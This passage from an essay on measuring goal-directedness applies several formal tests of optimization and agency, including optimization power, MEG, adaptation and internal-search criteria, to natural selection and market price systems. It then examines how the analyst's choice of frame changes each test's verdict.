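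Even on Grafen's reading, the theorem doesn't predict where a population will end up. Fisher himself expected improvement and deterioration to roughly cancel out, keeping the general level of adaptation nearly constant. *Host–parasite coevolution* notes that he thought evolution in other species probably caused more deterioration than climate did. Grafen models a population in which the optimum value of a trait moves at a steady speed. The population ends up trailing the optimum by a fixed distance, which is larger when selection is weaker or when mutation supplies less variation. From then on, selection raises mean fitness exactly as fast as the moving optimum lowers it.

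### Organisms that act as if they maximize

Grafen's larger project, Formal Darwinism, concerns individuals rather than mean fitness. Ecologists often predict an animal's behavior by assuming it is trying to leave as many offspring as possible. Grafen tries to justify this by proving links between changes in gene frequencies and the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. He proves that if every individual has the best feasible trait, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no feasible alternative would spread. He also proves the converse. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all individuals face the same problems, and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common each trait is. Grafen later allowed for social behavior by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

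Birch accepts the proofs but argues they don't show that populations settle where individuals maximize fitness. His main example is sickle-cell anemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. The variant then settles at one in nine copies of the gene. Mean fitness is as high as random mating allows, but only about 20% of people have exactly one copy of the variant, the fittest combination.

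If everyone instead starts with exactly one copy, every individual is as fit as possible, but the population is unstable because half of the next generation will have zero or two copies. So stability doesn't require most individuals to maximize fitness, and it isn't guaranteed even when all of them do.

A possible defense is that a stable population in which some individuals do badly is only temporary. A mutation might eventually give malaria resistance without sickle-cell disease, and selection would spread it. Birch thinks this may be true of particular traits, but it depends on whether the right mutation arises before the environment changes. He suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions and then checking whether a trait evolved under those conditions. In any case, Grafen's links would at most justify treating the hawk as a maximizer, not the process that produced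 it.

### Which events count as decisions

MEG can be applied to a moth population in which dark moths do 5% better on sooty trees and pale moths do 5% better on clean ones. The goal is for moths to have the fitter color. In this example, the two colors are equally common, and a mutation is equally likely to produce either color, whatever the state of the trees.

| What counts as a decision | How often it favors the fitter color | MEG per decision |
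|---|---|---|
| Which color a mutation produces | 50% | 0 |
| Which color one moth in the next generation has | 51.2% | 0.0003 nats |
| Which color's share rises, in a population of a million | almost always | 0.69 nats |

Natural selection gets the lowest possible score, a tiny score or the highest score possible with two options, depending on where the analyst looks for decisions. These scores are consistent, because a bias too small to notice in one moth is almost certain to show in the average of a million moths.

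Real mutations aren't completely random, but that doesn't make them goal-directed toward fitness. In the virus that causes COVID-19, mutations replace other chemical letters of the genetic code with U more often than chance would predict. MEG for fitness would still be zero if U were no more likely to appear where it helped, because knowing which changes would help wouldn't improve predictions of which mutations occur.

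The agent-versus-device test probably classes natural selection as a device, because the one-line selection equation predicts the size of every step. The goal of having only the fittest variant predicts the direction of change but not its speed, since an agent that could set the shares directly would finish in one generation instead of 284. If selection is constant and the observer records only whether each share rises or falls, the goal predicts as well as the equation, and the test can't separate them.

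### When traits have new effects

Over 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails reached the island of Aldabra from Madagascar. The island probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, while flying put them at risk of being blown out to sea. Their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and wiped them out, but after the island re-emerged, the same species recolonized it and again became flightless. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) uses the rails to show a population reaching the same end from separate starts.

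The rails also show how selection can pass the adaptation test from Kenton and colleagues. Wings had different effects on Aldabra, and the population changed as a result. In the model with the 5% variant, if an experimenter reversed the variant's effect once it had taken over, its share would fall back to 1 in 1,024 after another 284 generations. If the experimenter instead removed the variant's effect on reproduction, selection would no longer change its share. By contrast, a thermostat connected to a heater that cools would keep turning it on when the room was too cold.

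The experimenter has to wait, as with the mouse that learns from earlier days, because a reversal that lasts one generation moves the variant's share by little more than one percentage point. The population also needs some variation, so it can't respond if the old variant has disappeared and mutation never brings it back.

Selection seems to adapt in a way that a thermostat doesn't, even though the rule for updating the shares never changes. This depends on treating the shares as the population's policy rather than just its output, which seems reasonable because genes influence how organisms respond to each situation they meet. When flightless rails replace flying ones, the population responds differently to the same island, whereas a thermostat that switches on is only applying the response it already had. Selection is more like a neural network together with its training process, which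 Kenton and colleagues also count as an agent.

Selection passes only for certain goals. In the model of selfishness, suppose cooperators become ten times as useful to everyone, so that a population of cooperators would have a mean fitness of 6 instead of 1.5. Selfish individuals still have a fitness 0.1 higher than their neighbors, so they take over. The population doesn't adapt to a trait's effect on mean fitness, only to its effect on how much its carriers reproduce compared with others. It doesn't adapt to later benefits either. A variant that lowers fitness by 5% becomes rarer even if it is a necessary step toward another that would raise fitness by 20%.

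### Whether reproduction is a search

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of one optimizer producing another, because evolution produced human beings. But it is less clear that evolution meets their internal-search criterion. A population contains many variants at once, and those that do better reproduce more, which resembles a search. But no objective is represented anywhere in the system. No part of the population stores a definition of fitness or estimates a variant's score before copying it.

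A formal result gives some support to the idea that selection is a form of search. The multiplicative weights update algorithm makes repeated choices by giving each option a weight and choosing options in proportion to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by 1 + (a small constant × the option's payoff) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. *Making the most of potential* points out that if this constant instead grows without limit, the rule becomes the selection equation above, with fitness as the payoff.

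*Algorithms, games, and evolution*, by Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, extends the comparison to sexual reproduction. It treats each gene as a player in a repeated game, with the gene's variants as its possible moves. All the players receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the combination of variants. When all combinations have nearly equal fitness, a condition called weak selection, the standard equations of population genetics are identical to the equations for players who use multiplicative weights. An earlier paper, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), proves this for a population so large that chance has no effect, with random mating and no mutation.

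The proof rests on the fact that a variant spreads according to its average fitness across all the partners it might meet. Suppose there are two genes, A and B, with two variants each. The pair A1 and B1 has a fitness of 1.010, A2 and B2 have 1.008, and mismatched pairs have 0.990. If A2 and B2 each start with a share of 60%, then:

average fitness of A1 = 0.4 × 1.010 + 0.6 × 0.990 = 0.998

average fitness of A2 = 0.4 × 0.990 + 0.6 × 1.008 = 1.001

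A2 and B2 both become more common for the same reason, so the best pair, A1 with B1, eventually disappears. Without sex, parents would pass whole combinations to their offspring, and that pair would take over.

*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015) shows that the result doesn't require weak selection, but concludes that the match guarantees nothing about the population beyond what already follows from the population settling down. *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues don't show that the shares settle or that fitness keeps rising. The geneticist Thomas Nagylaki had already proved that the shares settle under weak selection.

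None of this supplies the missing objective, because the algorithm needs only a payoff after each round, and the program running it may contain no description of what produces the payoffs. The match between the equations is also weaker evidence of decision-making than it sounds. The selection equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with shares as prior probabilities and fitnesses as likelihoods, but that doesn't mean a population of bacteria is weighing hypotheses. Selection fails the internal-search criterion on a strict reading. It may pass on the looser reading, which requires only that the objective be deducible from the rules, because the selection equation shows that variants gain by out-reproducing others. But the equation doesn't show which traits will help them do so.

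### Who or what has the goal

Yudkowsky calls natural selection an optimization process without a mind. His measure lets him credit selection with producing eyes and wings without supposing that it has beliefs or plans. This fits the results above, provided the analyst chooses the ranking in advance. But the measure doesn't give evolution as a whole a single goal. Selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes, so any ranking that counts one of these changes as an improvement will count the other as a setback.

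Okasha uses this kind of disunity to decide when talk of agents is appropriate. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent if its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. A cactus has no mind, but it makes sense to describe its spines as part of a survival strategy. Okasha is much more suspicious of treating selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. The book's chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* argues that this is misleading because populations climb toward higher fitness only under particular conditions, and even then don't usually take the steepest route.

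Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can separate agents from non-agents so clearly. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (parts of the cell that have their own DNA) make the plant's male parts sterile, which helps those genes spread. Okasha says that male sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could equally say the plant tolerates it, much as people can have conflicting desires and still be agents. If unity comes in degrees, it can't by itself determine which things to treat as agents. But Okasha's case against treating selection as an agent doesn't depend on unity alone. A population that makes itself less fit, however unified it is, behaves little like an agent that chooses fitness.

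McShea disagrees with the usual view that evolution has no goals, and argues that most proposed large-scale trends would be goal-directed to some degree if they really occurred. On his account, the goal-directed entity is the lineage, and its ecology is the field that guides it. The ecology of Aldabra guided the rails toward flightlessness roughly as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium toward food. McShea says that this involves no intentions and doesn't make any outcome inevitable. Under field theory, a ball in a bowl is also slightly goal-directed, so his conclusion is closer to Flint's than to the view that evolution has a purpose.

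McShea's account does exclude some trends. If a lineage happens to get larger for a different reason each time, with nothing guiding the sequence, the trend is due to chance. Other trends follow from mathematics. The variation among an organism's parts can't be less than zero, so a lineage that starts near zero can only stay there or become more varied. McShea argues that neither kind of trend is goal-directed, because no physical field produces it. But if birds start near the smallest size at which they can survive and later become larger on average, the trend counts as goal-directed, because selection against smaller birds is a physical limit.

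McShea also requires a field to stay stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides. Aldabra stayed free of predators while the rails lost the ability to fly. But a male lizard's ecology includes the throat colors of the other males, which change as fast as the population does. The lizards' cycle therefore doesn't seem to meet McShea's requirement, even though selection drives every step.

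## Markets and price systems

The tests here apply to the price system, which includes prices and the rules that move them but not the people who trade. Economists often explain those rules with a story from Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century economist. An auctioneer calls out a price, and buyers and sellers reply with the amounts they would trade. The auctioneer raises the price if there is a shortage and lowers it if there is a surplus, and nobody trades until supply equals demand. Real markets rarely work like this, as Sunder notes in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), but the story gives a rule simple enough to calculate with.

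Suppose buyers want 100 − 2p units at a price of p, and sellers offer 3p. The amounts match at a price of 20, when 60 units change hands. Demand exceeds supply by 100 − 5p, which is negative when there is a surplus. In each round, the auctioneer multiplies this excess demand by a constant k and adds the result to the price.

| Round | Price if k = 0.1 | Price if k = 0.4 | Price if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
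| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 30 | 53.75 |

Each round multiplies the price's distance from 20 by 1 − 5k. If k is 0.1, the distance halves every round. If k is 0.4, the price jumps between 10 and 30 forever, and if k is 0.5, the distance grows by half each round until the formula gives a negative price. By Flint's definition, only the first of these markets is an optimizing system, because the other two react too strongly to settle at 20. Yet all three have the same buyers, sellers and equilibrium, and all three use the negative feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues took as the mark of purpose.

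MEG doesn't always detect the difference. Suppose the goal is the smallest possible gap between supply and demand, and the options in each round are to raise or lower the price by the step the formula gives. With k at 0.5, the price still always moves in the better direction, so the market scores the maximum of 0.69 nats per decision although its prices diverge. If leaving the price alone is a third option, it would have been the best choice at the start, so the market's first move scores only 0.12 nats out of a possible 1.10. The market with k at 0.1 gets the maximum with either set of options.

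The agent-versus-device test favors the device description, because the formula predicts every price exactly. An agent that wanted to balance supply and demand and could set any price would go straight to 20. The goal predicts the prices as well as the formula does only if k is 0.2, because the price then goes straight to 20.

### Prices that never settle

With several goods, prices may fail to settle even if they adjust smoothly. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, imagined three people and three goods. The first person owns one unit of A and wants A and B in equal amounts. The second owns a unit of B and wants equal amounts of B and C, and the third owns a unit of C and wants equal amounts of C and A. If the prices are a, b and c, then:

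excess demand for A = c ÷ (c + a) − b ÷ (a + b)

The first term is the amount the third person buys, and the second is the amount the first person sells. The formulas for B and C follow the same pattern, and all three markets balance only when the prices are equal.

Scarf let each of three prices change at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, and proved that the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices then stay constant. Suppose the prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 3 and their product is 0.28. The only equilibrium with the same sum of squares has all three prices at 1, where the product is 1. Since the product stays at 0.28, the prices never reach that equilibrium and circle it forever.

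This market, like a satellite, isn't an optimizing system, because a small shock permanently moves the prices to a different loop. Scarf also built examples with less extreme tastes and holdings, in which prices settle into a limit cycle. An analyst could count that cycle as a target set, but supply and demand still wouldn't balance.

Economists already knew that prices settle if there are only two goods, or if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases demand for each of the others. Scarf still thought instability was fairly common. He also saw that the model could be at fault, because its rule for adjusting prices might be wrong or real people's tastes might not clash in this way. Kumar and Shubik (2004) support the first doubt in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, where they found that the same equilibrium can be unstable under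 one adjustment rule and stable under another.

But the cycles also occur without the imaginary auctioneer. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) tested Scarf's model in a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Average prices settled when the model predicted they would, and cycled in the predicted direction when it predicted a cycle.

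### What a market could be said to want

Even when prices settle, it is unclear what goal the market has achieved. One candidate is efficiency, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient if people take prices as given, always want more of something, and are affected only by things that have a price.

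To prove this, suppose that a different division of the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new share must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as they have to spend. The new shares would then cost more in total than all the goods are worth, which is impossible.

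Many different outcomes are efficient, in the sense that they waste nothing. If Ann owned everything and cared only about herself, that would be efficient too. Because efficiency is compatible with nearly every way of dividing the goods, treating it as a market's goal does little to help predict which division the market will produce.

In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi proved that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which is a more specific goal. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they would gain from an extra unit of money, so people with more money usually count for more.

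For example, suppose Ann owns ten apples, Ben owns ten loaves, and both have logarithmic utilities that lead them to spend three-quarters of their income on apples. An apple then costs three times as much as a loaf, so Ann is three times as rich as Ben and ends up with 7.5 apples and 7.5 loaves. This outcome maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of 3 on Ann's and 1 on Ben's. If both instead spent three-quarters of their income on loaves, the weights would be 1 and 3. They would change because Ben owns the loaves, without anyone deciding that he should matter more.

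An analyst therefore has to find the equilibrium before writing down the goal. If the analyst allows every set of weights, a market that reaches equilibrium will always seem to perfectly pursue the goal that one set defines, just as a broken thermostat can seem to aim for whatever temperature it produces.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a market's total demand need not look like the demand of one rational person. Almost any continuous pattern of excess demand could come from some group of perfectly rational people, as long as no price gets too close to zero. Doubling all prices must leave the pattern unchanged, and people's planned purchases must equal their planned sales in total value.

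Two people are enough to show the problem. Suppose Ann now wants two apples with every loaf, while Ben wants two loaves with every apple. If an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, Ann has 20 to spend and Ben has 10, and together they ask for 10.5 apples and 9 loaves. If the prices are swapped, Ann has 10 and Ben has 20, and they ask for 9 apples and 10.5 loaves. In each case the other basket would have cost 28.5, less than the 30 they had between them. A single shopper who chose this way would prefer each basket to the other. Ann and Ben each choose consistently, but their combined choices are inconsistent because the price change moves money from one to the other.

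Some economic models replace a group, such as all consumers, with one "representative" person who maximizes utility. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this is unjustified even if everyone in the group maximizes utility, and that it usually leads to misleading conclusions. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv show that such a person exists only under strong conditions. For example, everyone's utility has to be linear in what they receive, so the thousandth apple would have to be worth as much as the first.

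These results are a serious problem for any test that looks for one stable goal. An analyst who fitted a goal to Ann and Ben's purchases at the first prices would wrongly predict their purchases at the second, even though neither had changed their mind.

### A committee with vetoes

Researchers often argue that if nobody can exploit a system, it must be maximizing some utility function. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, uses financial markets as a counterexample. They are very hard to exploit, but the distribution of wealth among traders is a hidden state that affects which trades the market as a whole will accept.

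In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the AI researcher Nate Soares describes a market of two people. Alice values a 1% increase in her peppers as much as a 2% increase in her mushrooms, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Suppose a mushroom costs three peppers and their goods are worth 90,000 peppers in total. If Alice owns everything, the market holds 60,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms. If Bob does, it holds 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. (Soares reverses the two ratios of peppers to mushrooms because of an error in a derivative, but his conclusion still holds.) Someone who knew the prices and the total wealth still couldn't tell how much of each good the market would hold.

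The market also cannot prefer either of these distributions of wealth to the other, because whoever would lose from the change would refuse it. Wentworth concluded that a market has incomplete preferences and resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. For some pairs of options, it keeps whichever one it already has.

Soares replied that competent traders would combine deals instead of vetoing each one separately. Suppose someone offers the market two deals. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. A committee whose members each have a veto rejects both, because each deal leaves one of them worse off. But if Alice and Bob accept both, Alice gains two peppers overall and can give one to Bob, which leaves each of them a pepper better off.

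Wentworth came to agree, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) withdraws part of the earlier claim. In its example, two people share a pizza, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Both can do better on average by signing a contract that makes each give up a veto with some probability. Such contracts would eventually give the group a single, complete set of preferences.

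This argument shows what traders have a reason to do, but they may not manage it if they disagree about which offers are likely or how to share the gains. In the dialogue, Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up certain gains. If traders did sign all the necessary contracts, the resulting goal would depend on what each owned and could bargain for at the time, much as Negishi's weights depend on who owns the bread.

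The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it was a mistake to look for such a goal, because a market could be useful to everyone in it without having a purpose. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he distinguished a market order from an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, which uses its resources according to one ranking of ends. A market order has no ranking of its own, but lets people with different and often conflicting ends make use of one another's efforts.

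### Traders who bid at random

Sunder started a course on computerized trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. He had his students write programs to trade with one another, and they asked him to enter one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a strategy with one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between the item's cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the item's value. Prices in a market of 12 copies of this program ended up close to the $82 to $86 range that theory predicted, and the market realized about 99% of the possible gains from trade, as much as the students had achieved when trading by hand. This surprised Sunder and Gode, who spent months looking for a bug that would explain it.

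Gode and Sunder (1993) reported a fuller experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Twelve traders took part in a double auction under five patterns of supply and demand, and each had information only about their own costs or values. In some markets the traders were business students, and in others they were programs that chose whole numbers from 1 to 200 at random. One version of the program was constrained so that it couldn't make offers that would lose money, and the other was unconstrained. Markets of students and markets of constrained programs both had efficiencies close to 99%. Markets of unconstrained programs had efficiencies of at most about 90%, and their prices didn't converge.

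Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, uses a small example to show that traders can all avoid losses without maximizing their total gain. Five buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The greatest possible total gain is 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses and the total gain is only 5.

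The auction makes this kind of matching less likely because only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count at any moment. A buyer who values the item at 10 bids 5 on average, while one who values it at 2 bids 1, so buyers who value the item more tend to trade first. In a simplified model with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of people who shouldn't trade, Sunder found that expected efficiency is at least about 80%.

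We can use the same ten people to calculate optimization power. There are 252 ways to choose which five of them end up with the five items, and only one gives the greatest total gain. If the baseline treats all 252 as equally likely, that outcome scores 8 bits. It scores only 1 bit if the baseline is random traders in the same auction, who reach it half the time. Both figures also depend on ranking outcomes by total gains in money, which treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

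### Criticism of the experiment

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes mainly from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' intelligence or desire for profit. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder called their constraint a budget constraint and treated it as imposed by the market. But a buyer may have more money than the item is worth to them, and an auctioneer doesn't know what it is worth to each buyer and has no reason to stop them from overpaying. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint describes traders who refuse to make themselves worse off, which is a simple kind of rationality. This seems right, and the poor results of the unconstrained programs show how much the constraint matters.

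Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converged. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.5 with the random programs but 1.7 with people. A program that used past bids to estimate which offers others would accept did about as well as people. The random programs can therefore get the goods to roughly the right owners without settling on a stable price.

Tubaro points out another hidden piece of rationality. Traders with several units had to buy their most valuable unit first or sell their cheapest one first. The auction rules alone don't require this order, but it helps the best trades happen early.

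The rules of the auction also matter more than Gode and Sunder suggested. In their experiment, every trade canceled all outstanding offers, which they presented as a simplification, and the remaining traders had to bid again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) simulated 200 random traders under this rule in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* and found an average efficiency of 91.0%. Efficiency fell to 49.7% when old offers stayed in place and each trader had only one chance to bid.

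### Where the optimization lies

No trader in the experiment tried to maximize anything, and no planner decided who got what. The auction's rules and the traders' refusal to trade at a loss together made the market efficient, and changing either one made it much less efficient. Flint would say that the market, like a tree, is an optimizing system as a whole, with no part that does the optimizing.

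Under the internal-search criterion, whether a market counts as an optimizer depends on the objective attributed to it. A double auction contains a small search, since it compares bids to find the highest and asking prices to find the lowest. But it doesn't represent the total gains from trade or score possible allocations by them, so it isn't an optimizer for efficiency. A central planner's computer program could be one. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, notes that a standard planning algorithm would reach an optimal outcome under the same theoretical conditions as a market. The market and the program could therefore allocate every item identically, even though only the program searches for the best allocation.

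The essay calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine." The market compares offers, but somebody else has to think of them. Gode and Sunder gave their traders fixed costs and values, so nobody had to discover a cheaper way to make anything. In a real economy, most of that discovery happens inside firms, which usually plan their activities instead of holding internal auctions.

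Bankruptcy then removes some of the firms that plan badly. The essay describes this as a weak form of natural selection, because firms can't reliably copy themselves. Bankruptcy also doesn't show which of a firm's many decisions caused it to fail. Much of the optimization in a real market therefore probably comes from people deliberately pursuing goals other than the efficiency of the market as a whole.

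### When costs and tastes change

Suppose a new technology increases supply from 3p to 8p. With k at 0.1, the price falls from 20 to 10 in one round, and production rises from 60 to 80. The rule stays the same and only its output changes, as with a thermostat in colder weather, even though the change looks like adaptation.

The adaptation test requires a change in the effect of raising the price. Suppose buyers start to treat a rising price as a sign that it will keep rising, so they want 5p − 40 units. Supply is still 3p, and supply and demand still match at a price of 20. But at 21 there is a shortage of 2 units, so the rule raises the price to 21.2, which makes the shortage larger. The price then rises to 21.44 and keeps climbing. On its own, the rule fails the test, as the thermostat did, because it keeps raising the price during a shortage even though this now makes the shortage worse.

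A market that includes its firms can pass, because a firm that learns its customers have changed will choose a different price or product. But the firms then seem to be doing the adapting, and Kenton and colleagues' method would probably identify each firm as an agent with its own profit as the goal, rather than the market as a single agent. A change in prices also isn't good evidence that a firm has adapted. If an experimenter lowers the costs of Gode and Sunder's random sellers, their asking prices fall on average, though none of them has learned anything.

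Whether the larger system passes also depends on the goal. Suppose making each unit starts to produce smoke that does 10 worth of harm to the neighbors. The output with the greatest total benefit falls from 60 to 48. But the neighbors aren't part of any trade, so the price stays at 20 and firms still make 60 units. Even with its firms included, the market doesn't adapt toward the goal of total benefit. A tax of 10 per unit would bring output down to 48, but legislators would have made that adjustment.

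## Which disagreements come from the analyst's choices

Many verdicts on the five cases changed when the analyst chose a different baseline, boundary or list of options. The table gives each test's usual verdict on each case and, in parentheses, a choice that can change it.

| Test | Thermostat | Bottle cap | River | Natural selection | Price system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | Positive (baseline) | Positive (baseline) | Positive (baseline) | Positive for a fitter variant (goal) | Positive for an efficient outcome (baseline) |
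| Flint's definition | Passes together with the room (boundary) | Fails (variables) | Passes (time span) | Passes if fitnesses stay fixed (target set) | Passes if prices settle (target set) |
| Agent-versus-device test | Borderline (list of goals) | Unclear (list of rules) | Device (goal) | Probably a device (variables) | Device (variables) |
| MEG | Maximum (mix of readings) | Zero or maximum (list of options) | Zero or moderate (list of options) | Anything from zero to maximum (which events are decisions) | Usually maximum (list of options) |
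| Adaptation test | Fails (boundary) | Fails (boundary) | Fails (variables) | Passes for reproductive success (goal) | Fails (boundary) |
| Internal-search criterion | Fails (boundary) | Fails (boundary) | Fails (meaning of "search") | Fails on a strict reading (meaning of "represented") | Fails for efficiency (goal) |

Some of this variation comes from differences between the systems rather than from the analyst's choices. A market whose prices diverge is a different system from one whose prices settle, so Flint's definition should treat them differently. But many conflicts arise because two tests rely on different assumptions about the same system, and these conflicts disappear when both tests use the same assumptions.

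### A conflict that disappears

Yudkowsky's measure gave ten molecules in a capped bottle 10 bits on the assumption that each molecule could have been outside, while MEG gave the cap 0 if it could only have been closed. The scores differ because the tests compared the capped bottle with different alternatives.

Suppose both tests instead consider the same two possibilities, a tight cap and no cap, which are equally likely by default. The goal is to keep all the water in for long enough that an open bottle would dry out. The default chance of this is one half, so the capped bottle scores 1 bit. MEG also gives the cap 1 bit (0.69 nats). With Filan's four possibilities (tight, loose, holed and missing), both tests give 2 bits. If a tight cap is the only possibility, both give 0.

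The conflict over the cap therefore came from the analyst's choices. The two tests still aren't equivalent, because reliable failure scores as highly as reliable success under MEG. A cap that always came off would get the maximum score under MEG but 0 bits for keeping the water in under the other test.

### A conflict that remains

MEG, the measure from MacDermott and colleagues, gives a working thermostat the maximum score, but the thermostat fails the adaptation test from Kenton and colleagues. The results still differ when the analyst makes the same choices for both tests. Suppose the analyst applies both to the thermostat alone, over one winter, with a comfortable room as the goal. Both tests use the same variables: the temperature reading, the position of the switch and the resulting temperature. The adaptation test also needs variables for the rules that connect these, but adding them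 doesn't change the MEG score.

No shared set of choices can make the two tests agree about both this thermostat and the version that checks its own effect and can reverse its rule. In an ordinary house the heater always warms the room, so the two thermostats switch at the same moments. MEG scores only behavior in the conditions a system meets, so it gives both the same score, whatever goal, options or time span the analyst chooses. The adaptation test distinguishes them, because only the second would reverse its rule if the heater started to cool the room.

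Similar comparisons show that improbable results, convergence, predictability from a goal, adaptation and internal search are five different properties, and that a system can have one without another. A program that prints stored digits and one that uses gradient descent can produce the same improbable answer, but only gradient descent converges on it again after a disturbance. A heater that is stuck on makes a room converge on one temperature, even if the goal of comfort predicts its switching no better than chance. Two tic-tac-toe programs can make identical moves even though only one searches. Natural selection adapts to changed consequences without an internal search, while a tic-tac-toe program with the old rules built in can search without adapting to new ones.

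### Why a verdict needs a frame

These comparisons show that different tests can disagree within one frame. Abel and colleagues argue that even under a single definition of agency, a system can count as an agent in one frame but not in another. They start from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behavior to them. Abel and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a further choice.

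An analyst can draw the boundary of an agent in different places. For example, if a program learns by trial and error and uses a neural network to process what it observes, the analyst can count the whole network and the random number generator as part of the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the surroundings. The agent's best policy can differ between these descriptions.

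The analyst's choice of variables can affect whether something passes a test for being the source of its own actions, although this property may seem more like a plain fact. A bird flaps its own wings, for example, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't start its own fall. Abel and colleagues treat Kenton and colleagues' method as a test of roughly this property, and they point out that it can find an agent with one plausible set of variables and no agent with another.

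Having a goal is the hardest condition to define. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A goal that gives every outcome a value of zero fits any behavior, because every action is then equally good. Abel and colleagues count whatever principle rules out such goals as part of the frame. The analyst also has to decide which changes count as adaptation. On this point they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

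Abel and colleagues make a good case that a verdict requires these choices, but not that different choices always change the verdict. If every sensible frame gave the same verdict for a person, that person's agency would depend on a frame only in the sense that somebody had to pick one. They claim that, for many systems, whether each condition is met varies with the frame, but they don't work out how often the combined verdict changes. They also give no formal proof or exact definition of a frame, which they leave for later work.

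### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but speed also depends on a reference frame, and a simple rule converts it between frames. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h relative to a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Observers in every frame also agree on whether the passenger reaches the dining car.

Two analysts who use the same frame will get the same MEG score. Even if the score only describes how well a formal model fits a system, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, the fit isn't a matter of opinion once someone has specified the model.

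Converting results from one frame to another is harder. Yudkowsky's measure is easy to adjust for a new baseline. If an outcome at least as good as the actual one is 16 times less likely under the new baseline, the score rises by 4 bits. Nobody has a similar rule for changing the boundary. Knowing that a thermostat fails the adaptation test by itself doesn't tell us whether the thermostat and its designers would pass together.

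Some comparisons hold whatever baseline the analyst chooses. If the ranking of outcomes stays the same, a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. So if a working thermostat keeps a room comfortable and one wired backwards doesn't, the working one never scores lower for comfort.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, explicitly compares value to motion and proposes that value depends on a frame while the laws relating frames are universal. Each agent's goals set its frame, but agents can still agree on a price for a resource they share. In the theory, an extra unit of the resource is worth the total weight of an agent's goals divided by the number of units the agent has. An extra unit is therefore worth 2 to an agent with a total weight of 6 and 3 units, and 1 to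 an agent with a total weight of 2 and 2 units. They trade until the first has 3.75 units and the second has 1.25, when an extra unit is worth 1.6 to both.

This invariant, the common price, still depends on how the analyst scales each agent's goals. Doubling the second agent's weights would not change how it divides its own resources among its goals, but the agents would now trade until they had 3 and 2 units. The theory also assumes that both parties are agents with known goals, so it can't help decide whether a river is an agent.

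Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that researchers might judge frames by how well they predict or explain behavior, as Dennett did with stances. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), specifying a system includes choosing what to observe, what to count as an object and how long to watch. The paper compares systems only when these choices match.

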